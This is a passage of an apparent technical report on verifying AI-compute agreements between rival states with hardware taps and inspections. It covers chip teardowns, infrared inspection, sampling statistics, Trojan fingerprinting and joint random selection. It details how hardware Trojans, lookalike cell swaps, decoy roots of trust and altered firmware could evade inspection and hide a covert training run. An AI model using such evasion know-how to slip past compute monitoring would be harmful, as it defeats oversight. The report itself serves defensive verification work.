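If half of the risk comes from a common cause, the Verifier loses more than a third of the benefit of voting. If all of it does, three processors are no better than one. Even when the risks are independent, voting helps only if each processor is less than 50% likely to be compromised. If each had a 60% chance of being compromised, the chance that a majority would be compromised is 64.8%.

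Mavroudis and colleagues require supply chains that don't cross, so using different brands is not enough. They note that if all the chips come from one design house, duplication protects only against attacks during manufacturing. The processors would also run the same firmware, so a backdoor in it would affect every vote. One altered sensor could send the same false reading to all three processors, and the component that counts the votes could also be tampered with.

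It also matters who compromised each processor. Suppose one came from the United States, another from China, and the third from a company in a neutral country. If the American and Chinese processors both contained Trojans, they would probably give opposite answers, which is less dangerous than two Trojans with the same owner. But the neutral processor would then have the deciding vote, and the two governments would again have to find a company that both trusted.

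### Splitting a secret between chips

Duplicating a device usually creates more copies of its secrets. Mavroudis and colleagues avoided this in Myst, a circuit board with 120 tamper-resistant smart-card chips. The chips work in groups, and each chip holds only a share of its group's signing key. To create the key, each chip picks a secret number and calculates a public value from it. The chips exchange hashes of these values before revealing them, so that none can change its value after seeing the others'. The public values add up to the group's public key. The secret key is the sum of the secret numbers, but no chip ever calculates that sum, and the chips can sign messages together without it.

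A thief would have to compromise every chip in the group to steal the key. With three chips, each with the same independent 10% risk, the probability of that is 0.1%. But any one of the three can block a signature by not taking part. If the group instead allows any two of the three to sign, it takes two compromised chips to steal the key or to block a signature, so the risk of each is 2.8%.

With 40 groups of three, the board produced 77 signatures a second, and the time for each signature hardly changed as groups grew. That would be enough for a sensor or tap that signs a summary of its log every second. Splitting the key this way would prevent one bad chip from forging reports, but it wouldn't protect the traffic, which a tap has to read to record. The design also relies on the chips running trustworthy software and on a trusted operator choosing the chips. In an agreement between rivals,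 both sides would have to approve the software and the choice of chips.

### Reconfigurable chips

An FPGA, the type of reconfigurable chip Huang chose for his own device, is a compromise between an old processor and a modern custom chip. It is much faster than a 6502, but its maker still can't foresee exactly how the owner will use it. Petrie and Aarne list it among their options for the guarantee processor, partly because its repeating structure might make physical changes easier to spot. The owner could also load different circuits that do the same job, so a Trojan designed for one would probably fail on another.

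This protection is weakest at an FPGA's high-speed network connections, which carry all of a network tap's traffic. They are normally fixed circuits, because configurable ones would be too slow, so the owner can't rearrange them. Kütt and Glaser's earlier information barrier used an FPGA and a modern processor running Linux. They moved to the Apple partly because systems with FPGAs typically contain extra controllers and proprietary firmware. The Myst board used an FPGA to pass messages between its smart cards. Its designers assumed that an attacker might control the FPGA, so the cards signed their messages to prevent it from altering them unnoticed.

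### Keeping verification off the AI chip

Simplicity is also a reason to keep verification off the AI chip itself, since a separate device can be slow, small and easy to examine. Baker and colleagues find the security problems most severe on the chip, because a chip that both runs AI and checks it has conflicting purposes. Its customers want speed, and one security expert told the researchers that it is "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. Baker and colleagues nonetheless describe on-chip and off-chip checks as layers that could back each other up, and think that on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margins of error.

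The record of security features on fast chips supports this concern. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken features made by leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data in use and anchoring trust in hardware. Some products have improved. Publicly known methods can now remove Apple's restrictions only from iPhones whose software is years out of date. But Apple controls the iPhone's design and wants it to be secure, while a Verifier may rely on a chip from a company that answers to the Prover.

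Baker and colleagues admit that dedicated security devices have a poor record too. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's devices, despite its high security certification. Separate devices also have to infer from outside what the AI chip is doing, and their estimates are imprecise. A Prover might hide a small share of its computing within the margin of error, and that share will matter more as developers learn to train capable models with less computing. Separate devices therefore seem most useful in the early years of an agreement, when small violations are not yet dangerous.

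### Devices that have to be fast

The main practical objection to simple devices is their speed, since even a tap between servers has to keep up with about 100 gigabytes a second. The Apple takes in at most 20,000 one-byte readings a second, so the job would take five million of them. Even a processor with a billion clock ticks a second would have to handle 100 bytes per tick, which would require many circuits working in parallel. The added circuitry would make a Trojan easier to hide.

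Hardware that fast exists, but it isn't simple. Nvidia's ConnectX-8, which connects a server to the network, handles up to 100 gigabytes a second and includes programmable processors. Petrie and Aarne think this kind of component could serve as the guarantee processor, partly because it is typically simpler than a server's main processor. It is still far too complex for a person to check transistor by transistor.

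Dividing the work among slower devices makes each one easier to check but requires more of them. Cankaya and colleagues expect FPGA-based devices to handle links of 100 gigabits a second. Covering 100 gigabytes a second would take eight of them, or 24 with three-way voting. If each of the 24 had an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 92%. If the risk came entirely from the three makers, so that a dishonest maker corrupted all eight of its devices, the chance would stay at 27.1%. Either way, the Prover would have to rely on confinement.

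Sampling could let a simple, slow processor check a very fast link, because the number of records that a Verifier has to check depends on what fraction of them is false, not on how much traffic there is. Part of the tap would still have to run at full speed to select the sample, but it would only have to copy some of the traffic and skip the rest, which takes much less circuitry than analyzing it. If the Prover could predict the selection, it could send forbidden traffic while the tap wasn't recording. To prevent this, the two sides could make the selection with jointly generated random numbers, like those in the gateway.

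Trusted clusters have no such shortcut, because they have to re-run parts of the Prover's training on modern AI chips. The Verifier can surround these chips with network parts from suppliers it trusts and compare results from several makers' chips. But different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the Verifier has to accept small discrepancies even between honest results, and a Trojan could hide its changes among them. Software can now make results repeat exactly on one type of chip, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published such software for a leading model. The Verifier could then demand an exact match with the Prover's declared results, but it would have to use the Prover's own type of chip, which may contain the Prover's backdoor.

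## Whether a teardown can show that a chip matches its design

An open design protects the two sides only if the factory followed it, and voting between processors works only if most of them are uncompromised. The most direct way to check both conditions is a teardown, in which inspectors take a device apart and compare it with the reference design, the agreed description of what should be inside. They work from the outside in because the early steps are cheap and leave the device working.

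| Step | What it can reveal | What it misses | State of the unit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | Extra boards, modems and antennas; a battery of the wrong size | Parts that look right but have the wrong contents | Working, with broken seals |
| X-ray | Parts hidden under or inside others; the size and number of dies in a package | Transistors and stored code | Working |
| Infrared imaging | Extra, missing or resized blocks, such as memories | Single gates in modern chips, upper wiring, changes to dopants | Working |
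| Electron microscope | Changed transistors and, layer by layer, changed wires | Most changes to dopants; circuits that look alike | Chip destroyed |
| Reconstructing the circuit from the layout | A layout that does something other than the agreed circuit | A Trojan in the agreed circuit itself | No further damage |

### The case and the circuit board

Inspectors first open the case, photograph both sides of the circuit board and compare the photos with those of a unit that both parties accept as genuine. Electronics factories already use cameras this way to catch missing or misplaced parts. Every component should also appear in the bill of materials, and every connection in the schematic. This inspection would have exposed the implants in the Ledger wallets.

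A teardown is much less reliable when the parts look right. Huang's *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* (2024) explains that factories still check a component mainly by its markings and finish, such as the typeface, the position of the mark beside the first pin and the material of the plastic. Many chips carry electronic serial numbers, but there is usually no easy way to check them with the chip's maker. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) describes dissolving the plastic of memory cards labelled as the same product from the same brand and finding that the chips inside varied widely. The altered Trezor wallets would have been even harder to catch, because their replacement processor was the correct type and a photograph of it would have matched.

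X-rays can show parts that a camera can't reach, such as chips thin enough to sit between the layers of a circuit board, which Bloomberg's disputed 2018 report mentioned. Inside a chip's package, X-rays reveal the size of the die and the fine wires that connect it to its contacts, so they can expose a second die or one of the wrong size. They show very little of the circuits, because silicon is nearly transparent to the kind of X-rays used in security scanners. Inspectors also need an X-ray of a clean unit for comparison. The airport scanners that cleared Hezbollah's pagers are used to detect known threats, not small differences between battery packs.

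### Taking a chip apart

None of these checks would detect a Trojan that a foundry adds to a chip's circuits. Inspectors normally have to delayer the chip to find one, which destroys the chip.

Inspectors begin by dissolving the package to free the die. The transistors lie beneath a stack of wiring layers. A scanning electron microscope can resolve details a few nanometers across, but it images only the surface, so the inspectors photograph the top layer, polish or etch it away, and repeat until they reach the transistors. A single layer can require thousands of overlapping pictures, which software stitches into one map.

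*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that imaging a chip's contact layer, which joins the transistors to the first wires, costs 16 times as much as imaging a wiring layer. Inspectors who only want to see the transistors and their contacts can save effort by grinding the chip down from the back instead of removing the wiring layer by layer.

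The images are useful only if inspectors can connect them to the agreed design. Baker and colleagues divide this into two comparisons. The first is between the images and the layout. A mismatch means that someone changed the chip after the designer finished the layout, or that the microscope or software produced an error.

The second comparison is between the layout and the circuit it should contain. Software identifies the transistors and the connections between them from the shapes in the layout, and lists them in a netlist. Inspectors compare this with the netlist of the agreed design. They have to check separately for analog additions, such as the capacitor in the A2 Trojan.

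Inspectors could instead run the design software again and see whether it produces the same layout. Baker and colleagues point out that the software doesn't always give the same result twice, and that designing a modern chip can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. The small chip in a sensor would take much less computing.

### A blind test on four generations of chips

Few teams have tested the first comparison on complete chips and published everything. The main example is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues in Germany and Belgium. They used four chips of their own design, from the 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer generations. Because the chips had already been made, the red team could not add Trojans to them and made small changes to the design files instead. The blue team then had to find every mismatch without knowing where to look, just as it would if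 the foundry had altered the chips.

The blue team ground down the chips and photographed the transistor level from the back with an electron microscope. Software then compared each standard cell (one of the ready-drawn blocks from which designers assemble digital circuits) with an example of its type. The team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all on the 28-nanometer chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, and a person had to look at each false alarm.

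Six of the changes on each chip replaced one standard cell with another, as a foundry employee might do to alter what a circuit does. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, searched the same images for these swaps with a new method.

| Chip generation | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
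| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The original software compared whole pictures of cells, so smudges and uneven brightness could cause errors. The new method uses only the vias, the vertical metal plugs that connect a cell to the wiring and show up as bright dots. It lines up pictures of 50 copies of each type of cell and keeps the dots that appear in most of them as the pattern for that type. It flags a cell if its dots fit another type's pattern better than the pattern of the type named in the design. The method did badly on the 65-nanometer chip because bright flaws in the images looked like vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together, since the methods tend to fail for different reasons.

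Finding all 24 swaps is encouraging, but the images and altered designs had been public for years, so this was not a second blind test. The sample was also small, and the red team had picked the replacement cells at random, whereas an attacker would pick ones that look like the originals.

### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues then compared every pair of equally wide cells that perform different functions, to see how well such an attacker could do. In the 28-nanometer library, five pairs had identical patterns of vias. The 90- and 40-nanometer libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometer library had none, although its closest pairs shared 97% of their vias. In most of these pairs, one cell does the opposite of the other. For instance, an XOR gate outputs a one when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate does so when they agree.

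A sharper image of the same layer would not distinguish two cells whose vias are in the same places. Removing layers from the front to see the lowest wires would help distinguish some pairs, but the researchers expect others to show little or no difference there.

The team altered the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor, to show what an attacker could do with these pairs. Swapping three cells in a 65-nanometer version, or two in a 28-nanometer version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, and neither change required moving a wire. The team did not manufacture the altered chips. An ordinary test would reveal the change as soon as a program did something it should not be allowed to do. A Trojan that waited for a trigger would escape such a test, but would need many more swaps.

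Designers can fix this by telling their software not to use the cells that are easily confused. At 28 nanometers, this ruled out nine cell types, and the resulting processor was 0.013% larger, with similarly tiny penalties in speed and power. An attacker could still insert one of the nine, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Two states designing a network tap together could put this rule in the reference design before any chips are made.

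The finding comes from only four libraries, so it is less clear how far it extends. Liu and colleagues (2024) found no identical patterns in a 55-nanometer library, but warned that many cells looked similar. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in newer generations, whose cells are more regular, but haven't tested any.

Computing time is not an obstacle at this scale. An ordinary laptop analyzed the images of the 28-nanometer chip in about a day, and a person spent another two to four hours on the analysis. These figures exclude preparing and photographing the chip, which takes laboratory equipment and skilled staff.

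Both studies would also have missed a change confined to the wiring above the transistors, because they examined only the transistor level. They didn't look for changes to the dopants either. Dorschel and colleagues expect that imaging the dopants across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult. A full inspection would have to cover the dopants and every wiring layer as well.

### Looking through the silicon with infrared

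Huang developed infrared in-situ inspection (IRIS) to inspect a chip without destroying it or sending it to a laboratory. IRIS examines the actual chip that the owner will use, after the factory has soldered it to the board.

Silicon absorbs visible light but becomes transparent in the infrared, between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometers, as the photons' energy becomes too low for it to absorb. Camera sensors are also made of silicon, so they lose sensitivity over the same range, but in a narrow band a chip is fairly clear and an ordinary sensor still works. Huang estimates that at 1,000 nanometers the sensor has about a tenth of its peak sensitivity and 0.3 millimeters of silicon lets through about a tenth of the light. The image is therefore about 100 times fainter than in visible light, which a brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds make up for.

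A lamp shines through the back of the chip, and the lowest layer of metal reflects the light into a camera whose infrared filter Huang has removed. This requires the back of the silicon to be bare, as it is on many phone chips and larger processors but not on chips sealed in plastic. By 2024 Huang had built a machine that scans a chip automatically, taking seconds per square millimeter. Most users would have a cheaper manual setup and compare their pictures with reference images from such a machine.

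Light cannot show details much smaller than its wavelength, so IRIS has a resolution of about one micron, or 1,000 nanometers. How much an inspector can learn therefore depends on the chip's generation. Logic gates on a 130-nanometer chip are large enough that Huang expects to be able to count them. A typical gate on a 28-nanometer chip is 0.8 microns tall and blurs into its neighbors. On a 22-nanometer chip, he could still rule out more than a couple of dozen hidden flip-flops, which are circuits that each store one bit.

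Memory is easier to measure than logic. In a post on bunniestudios, Huang explains how he arrived at his limit on how much memory could be hidden in the Baochip-1x. Each memory block has a row of amplifiers that serve its columns, and these are big enough to count, unlike the storage cells. An extra block would be obvious, and a wider block would have extra amplifiers. Extra rows are harder to detect, because an inspector has to infer the number of rows from the block's size and the published design. Adding a row with standard tools would also noticeably enlarge the circuits that select rows. But someone in the foundry could draw a custom row by hand, so Huang's limit is a few dozen bytes rather than zero. Inspectors could examine a suspicious block with an electron microscope, but doing so would destroy the chip.

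IRIS can't show most of the wiring or any change to the dopants. Huang proposes to cover part of this gap with scan chains, which factories use to find manufacturing defects. A scan chain links the chip's one-bit stores in a line. The tester loads a pattern of bits, runs it through the gates between the stores and reads out the result, which shows whether small groups of gates are wired correctly. A Trojan could detect the test and output the right results, but it would need an unaltered copy of the circuit and some logic to switch between that copy and the altered one. IRIS limits the room for that extra circuitry.

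Huang describes the combination as probabilistic, and he has not yet proved how much logic a Trojan would need to fool it. Chip makers also keep their test patterns secret and often disable the scan chain before selling the chip, because an attacker could use the chain to read stored secrets. Two states could avoid this in their own device by leaving the chain active until both had tested the chip, then disabling the chain permanently.

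### Leading-edge chips

An inspector has far fewer options for checking a modern AI chip. Harack and colleagues write that no known non-destructive technique can image such a chip's tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers. Even a state with extensive resources probably could not prove that a particular chip was clean without destroying it.

The nearest thing to an exception is X-ray ptychography, which reconstructs a three-dimensional image from the way X-rays scatter. In 2024 a team at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute used it to image a tiny piece of a commercial 7-nanometer-generation chip at a resolution of 4 nanometers, and could make out individual transistors. But according to Huang, imaging 20 cubic microns takes about three hours. At that rate, a chip five millimeters square with circuits five microns deep would take about 2,000 years. Harack and colleagues' statement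 therefore holds for whole chips, although the obstacle is now speed more than resolution.

Destructive inspection is faster, and Baker and colleagues suggest ways to speed it up further. A chip can have up to 100 layers. Inspectors could strip 100 copies of the chip, each to a different layer, and photograph them all at once instead of working through a single chip layer by layer. They could also use several electron beams on each layer and examine several samples of it at once, since they need several samples anyway to filter out noise. If each chip cost $30,000, 100 copies would cost $3 million, which a government could afford, though it would also need a great deal of laboratory equipment. Inspectors could save more time by scanning only certain components, such as the security module that holds the keys.

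These ideas address the concern that delayering would take too long, but not Harack and colleagues' objections that inspectors destroy the chips they learn about and that nobody knows how to prove two chips identical. Using 100 copies works only if the copies are alike. If a foundry changed the masks to add a Trojan, every copy would contain it, and inspectors would see its part in each layer. If somebody had tampered with only one of the 100, inspectors would see just one layer of that chip and could easily miss the change.

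The published tests also used far less advanced chips. If its false-alarm rate stayed the same, the 2023 software would raise about 330,000 false alarms on a chip with a billion standard cells. Better software would reduce that number, but the rate was highest on the newest chip in the study, and leading AI chips are several generations newer. Some of the latest manufacturing processes, such as Intel's 18A, also run power wires across the back of the chip, which would block infrared light and make it harder to grind down from that side.

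Inspectors would also need the layout, which is a trade secret. Harack and colleagues expect companies and their governments to guard it closely, and conclude that rivals would have to either build such chips together or keep them outside the part of the system that both sides need to trust. FlexHEG takes the second approach by putting the checks in a separate processor.

The designers of the separate processor can therefore choose which generation of manufacturing process to use. Huang favors the 22- and 28-nanometer generations for security chips, because chips made with them can run at about a billion cycles a second and cost the least per transistor. A chip from an older generation would be slower but easier to inspect, since larger circuits show up more clearly in both infrared and electron-microscope images. If the chip only signs the readings of a power sensor, a 90- or 130-nanometer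 process would probably be fast enough.

### Decoys

Scanning only the security module would leave a gap that Baker and colleagues mention in a footnote. Even if inspectors delayer the chip's root of trust and find that it matches the agreed layout, it could be a decoy, a genuine block that doesn't control the rest of the chip. The main processor might start from a hidden memory without waiting for the root of trust's approval, while the root of trust checked a clean copy of the firmware and signed a report about that copy. Rashid's attack on the Ledger Nano S worked in a similar way, because a real security chip checked code that the other processor wasn't running.

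To rule out a decoy, inspectors have to follow the connections that leave the block. One should keep the main processor off until the firmware passes its check, and others should lead to the memory the processor actually starts from. These wires can cross much of the chip in the upper layers, which neither infrared nor an image of the transistors will show. The inspectors also have to establish that the processor has no other way to start, for example through a connection left over from factory testing. This depends on the whole chip, so they may lose most of the savings from scanning only one small block.

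Tests of the chip's behavior help somewhat. Inspectors can load firmware with an invalid signature and confirm that the chip refuses to run it. But a malicious designer could make the chip run such firmware only after receiving a secret signal.

The problem is easier when the root of trust is a separate chip on the only path between the AI chip and the outside world. Inspectors can then check much of this placement from the circuit board, whose connections are large enough to trace with a camera and an X-ray. They can also delayer the whole chip, because it is small, instead of one corner of a large one. They would still have to make sure that the AI chip has no second path, such as a hidden radio.

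### Who runs the teardown

The same images can lead to different conclusions depending on who controls the process. To answer Bloomberg's report, Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine its boards. The firm may have done its work well, but a company that chooses the samples can choose clean ones. Karpelès, by contrast, bought his tampered Ledger wallet himself.

In an agreement between rivals, the side that distrusts a device should pick the units to open. The Prover would choose from the taps that the Verifier delivers, to look for spying, and the Verifier would choose from taps already installed, to look for changes made by the Prover. Neither should announce its choice until the other can no longer swap the unit. Staff from both sides would then have to stay with the unit until the microscope work is finished, or the side that the result goes against could claim that somebody had altered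 the unit on the way.

Control of the reference design matters just as much. The 2023 study created its mismatches by changing the design files rather than the chips, and the images could not show which had changed. A party that controls the only copy of the layout could therefore make an unaltered chip look tampered with, or hide a real Trojan by adding it to the file before the comparison. The two sides can prevent this by agreeing on the layout before manufacture and each keeping a copy of the file and its hash. Each should also run the comparison with its own software, because a program that skipped the altered cells would report a perfect match.

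Each side's inspectors should be free to report their findings independently. According to Karpelès and Grand, Ledger and Trezor each received reports of tampered wallets months before publicly confirming any. If a treaty required both governments to approve each report, either could suppress a finding that embarrassed it.

Publishing the images as well as the verdict lets others check the work. Dorschel and colleagues could identify the lookalike cells only because the 2023 team had released its pictures and design files. For a tap with an open design, publication reveals little that isn't already public. The maker of an advanced AI chip would object, because detailed images of every layer amount to a copy of the layout. In that case, only inspectors from the two governments might ever see the images.

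The two sides could also test their inspectors by altering a few cells in a copy of the reference design. The test would be informative only if the changes were as hard to see as those a capable attacker would make.

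## What inspected samples say about the devices left unopened

Delayering destroys a chip, so inspectors can't fully examine the chips that will be used and have to judge them from a sample. Harack and colleagues point out that even dozens of clean chips don't guarantee that the next one is clean. How much inspectors can learn from a sample depends mostly on how many altered devices a cheater needs.

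### How many devices to open

Suppose a batch contains N devices, K of them altered, and inspectors open n devices chosen at random. The chance that they open at least one altered device is

P = 1 − (N − K)/N × (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − K − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

If 100 of 10,000 network taps are altered, the first one opened at random has a 9,900 in 10,000 chance of being clean. If it is, the second has a 9,899 in 9,999 chance, and so on. The chance that the first 294 are all clean is just under 5%, so a sample of that size has just over a 95% chance of including at least one altered tap.

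| Altered devices among 10,000 | Openings needed for a 95% chance of including one | Chance that 294 openings include one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 294 | 95% |
| 10 | About 2,590 | 26% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 2.9% |

The number of devices inspectors must open depends much more on the share that were altered than on the size of the batch. In a batch of a million devices with 1% altered, opening about 300 would still be enough. With only 100 altered, inspectors would have to open about 29,500.

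These figures assume that inspectors recognize every altered device they open. If they miss one in ten at random, they need to open only about 330 devices instead of 294. But some misses are systematic. An inspection that photographs only the transistors will miss a change to the upper wiring every time, even if inspectors open all 10,000 devices.

A single teardown can reveal a Trojan in the masks if every chip has it. But a mask usually holds many copies of a small chip, perhaps 30 if the chip is five millimeters square, and the foundry could alter just one of them. Inspectors would then have to open about 90 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of including an altered one. If the factory recorded each chip's position on the mask, inspectors could instead open one chip from each position, 30 in all.

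At $30,000 each, 294 AI chips would cost only about $8.8 million, so laboratory work would probably limit inspections more than the price of the chips. Dorschel's team needed two to four hours of human analysis for one 28-nanometer chip. At that rate, 294 chips would take roughly 600 to 1,200 hours, plus the time to prepare and photograph them.

Less intensive inspections can cover more devices. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover scan the devices it receives and do more intensive teardowns on a random sample. The Verifier would routinely inspect a random sample of the tamper-evident enclosures. Opening an enclosure only breaks its seals, so the Verifier could keep doing this for years. If it opened 50 of the 10,000 taps each month and 100 were altered, its chance of opening at least one altered tap would be about 40% in the first month, 78% within three months and 95% within six.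 A Prover that needed its altered taps for only three months might still avoid detection.

### When one altered device is enough

Random inspection can severely limit cheating that requires many altered devices, as Harack and colleagues point out, but not cheating that requires only one.

Hiding a large training run would usually take many altered devices. A data center with 100,000 AI chips and one tap for each eight-chip server would have 12,500 taps. To hide training on 1,000 of the chips, the Prover would have to alter the 125 taps on their servers, or 1% of the total. If the Verifier opened about 295 taps picked at random, it would have a 95% chance of opening at least one altered tap. The Prover could lower that risk by hiding a smaller run, but a smaller run is less valuable.

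Harack and colleagues give an example of cheating that needs only one altered device. From inside the secured boundary around a group of AI chips, the device could give an outsider access to large amounts of unencrypted data. Opening hundreds of other devices would almost certainly not reveal it.

Sampling therefore tends to protect the Verifier better than the Prover. Hiding anything important usually takes false reports from many taps at once, but one tap may be enough for theft, so the Prover has to rely more on confinement.

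The Verifier also faces the single-device problem if it relies on a few crucial devices. In the design proposed by Cankaya's team, one altered gateway could hide a great deal. But when few devices are needed, it is practical for inspectors to destroy most of what they buy. Suppose the two sides ordered 20 gateways, one of them altered, then opened 18 and installed the other two. They would have a 90% chance of opening the altered one. Doing the same with taps would mean destroying nine for every one installed, or 112,500 in the data center above.

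### Fingerprints for the unopened chips

Inspectors can also measure the chips they leave intact. A Trojan's extra gates use a little power and can slow the signals that pass through them. Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007), in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, proposed using such side effects to extend the result of a teardown to the rest of a batch. Inspectors record the power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions of a few chips, then take those chips apart to confirm that they contain no Trojans. The recordings serve as a fingerprint for the batch, and inspectors use a statistical test to compare every remaining chip with it.

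The main difficulty is that two untampered chips never behave exactly alike, because small manufacturing variations make some run faster or use more power than others. Agrawal's team tried the method on encryption circuits with Trojans that took up 0.01% to 1.4% of the circuit's area. The team used a statistical technique to separate the random differences between chips from the pattern they share, because simply comparing power use was not enough. Jin and Makris write in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* that this works when the Trojan is fairly large and the chips vary little.

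Jin and Makris measured timing instead. A Trojan of a few gates hardly changes a chip's total power use, but it may noticeably delay the one signal that passes through it. They simulated 990 clean copies of a small encryption circuit and 800 copies with Trojans, varying gate timing by up to 7.5% in either direction to imitate manufacturing variation. They recorded how long each of 64 outputs took to respond to 163 test inputs, which gave 10,432 delays per copy.

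For each of the 64 outputs, the researchers then reduced each chip's delays to three numbers and plotted the chip as a point in three-dimensional space. They drew the tightest surface without dents that enclosed the clean chips' points. A chip was suspect if its point fell far outside the surface for any output.

The method detected every Trojan that changed a signal, although each had the area of only four simple gates, or 0.13% of the circuit. It was worse at detecting a counter six times as large, which was connected to a signal but did not alter it and so added much less delay. Jin and Makris concluded that the method needed more work for Trojans of this kind. Such Trojans include those that leak secrets by radio, so the weakness matters most to the Prover.

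Another obstacle to using this method on real chips is that inspectors would have to destroy the reference chips to prove they were clean. That would mean 990 openings, more than three times the 294 in the earlier example. The simulated circuit was also tiny, with an area of about 3,100 simple gates.

Later research has not removed the problem of variation. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) notes that the effect of a very small Trojan can be indistinguishable from normal variation even when inspectors have chips they know are clean. One response is self-referencing, which compares measurements from the same chip and so needs no clean reference chips. A chip that is slow overall will be slow in both measurements, so the difference between chips largely cancels out. But variation within a chip does not cancel out, and it might well hide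 a Trojan as small as A2.

Even an unreliable fingerprint could help inspectors choose which chips to open. Suppose a test flags half of all altered chips and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a batch of 10,000 with one altered chip, inspectors would open about 100 flagged chips and have a 50% chance of opening the altered one. Opening 100 at random would give them a 1% chance. But an attacker who knew the test would try to keep the Trojan's effects within the normal range, so the real detection rate could be far below half.

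The same approach should work better on circuit boards, where an implant is large compared with the normal differences between units. Inspectors could X-ray every tap, open a random sample to confirm that those taps are clean, and compare the X-rays of the rest with theirs.

### Choosing the sample together

The arithmetic works only if the sample is random and unpredictable. Specialists in nuclear arms control have studied how to arrange this between rivals, because their measuring instruments raise the same fears as a network tap. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues explain in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool* that the host country can protect its secrets by having the measurement done in its own facility with instruments it controls. But the inspectors then need some other reason to believe the result.

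The host wants to check the instrument for spying after the inspectors have finished with it, and the inspectors want to check it for tampering after the host has, but only one side can handle it last.

Joint random selection avoids this by using several copies of an instrument that the two sides develop together. The host examines all the copies, and the inspectors then choose one at random for the measurement and at least one other to take home and dismantle. Any left over stay under both sides' seals as spares. Both sides test the chosen copy together before the measurement. The host has therefore examined the instrument being used, but while it had the copies to itself it could not know which ones the inspectors would dismantle.

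Suppose there are ten copies of a device, and the inspectors choose one at random to use and four to take home. If the host alters one copy, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors will use it and a 40% chance that they will take it to their laboratory. Altering more copies makes it more likely that the inspectors will use an altered one, but also more likely that the host will be caught.

The draw has to come after delivery because the host may have the equipment for a long time. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours partly disassembling it while an inspector watched, and it stored the equipment between inspections. If a Verifier announced before shipping which taps it would open, the Prover could use its time with the equipment to alter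 only the others. Likewise, if the Prover announced too early which crates it would open, the Verifier could put clean taps in those crates.

Neither side should control the draw alone. A Verifier that had bugged one of its own taps could put that tap into service every time and let the Prover dismantle the rest. The two sides could instead base the draw on random numbers they generate jointly, as in the gateway design.

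They also need a fixed list to draw from. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes about secure chips for cryptocurrency systems, outlines a scheme in which the maker registers every chip in a public record before the draw. A public source of random numbers then determines which chips to destroy. After the inspectors publish their results, another random draw assigns the remaining chips to buyers. The maker therefore can't add clean chips for the inspectors or steer an altered chip to a particular customer.

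The workshop notes also suggest letting whistleblowers name chips for inspection, with a deposit to discourage false tips. This could help when only one device is altered, since one reliable tip would be more useful than opening thousands of devices at random.

### Proving which device was opened

After the draw, somebody could still swap the chosen device on its way to the laboratory. A chip normally proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it, but it can't do that after inspectors have taken it apart. An inspector could then present images of a different chip, and the other side could not easily show that they were false. The workshop participants considered stopping the teardown halfway and keeping the remains as evidence, or giving each chip a watermark, but did not settle on a protocol.

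If the device signed a new random number in front of both teams just before the teardown, the signature would show only that the right key was present. A Prover could move the chip that holds the key from an altered tap into a clean one before the inspectors collected it. The clean tap would then pass the test, as the tampered Ledger wallets passed theirs. The inspectors would also need physical identity marks on the case and board, recorded before the Prover was alone with the device.

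Custody is harder once a device has been used, because it may contain the Prover's traffic or keys. Arms control inspectors avoid this problem by taking home a copy that has never measured anything. But examining an unused tap can't show whether the Prover altered the installed ones. The Prover could erase a used tap's memory before handing it over, but that might also erase the malicious firmware the Verifier was looking for. Opening used taps in a jointly guarded laboratory on the Prover's territory would probably be better. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors have long worked with the host's representatives beside them at all times.

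Even with good custody, the two sides may disagree about what the inspectors found. The workshop participants considered registering some deliberately altered chips to catch inspectors who don't look carefully. They did not resolve what should happen if an inspector missed one of these chips, or reported a Trojan in a chip that nobody had altered on purpose. The plan also needs the maker's help, and it gives the maker an excuse for having altered chips. Testing inspectors with an altered copy of the reference design avoids both problems.

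Drawing another sample can settle some of these disputes. If an inspector reports a Trojan that came from the masks, the other side can open more chips from the same batch in its own laboratory and should find it too. If only one device was altered, there is no second copy to examine, so the two sides would have to judge the accusation from the images, what is left of the chip and the record of who had access to it.

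## Whether malicious firmware can be detected

Taking a chip apart shows inspectors its circuits, which stay the same for the chip's life, but the firmware may change. Someone with a signing key, or a few hours alone with the device, could replace the code the day after the inspectors leave, and the device would look the same, even in an X-ray.

A single device also contains several sets of firmware. Petrie and Aarne note that an AI accelerator typically has several components that run their own firmware, and that different manufacturers make these components. In a trusted cluster, the network cards, disk drives and power supplies would add more. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky reported that a group it called Equation could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from about a dozen brands, so that malicious code survived even when the owner erased the drive. Most drives had a command for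 loading firmware but none for reading it back, so owners had no easy way to check it.

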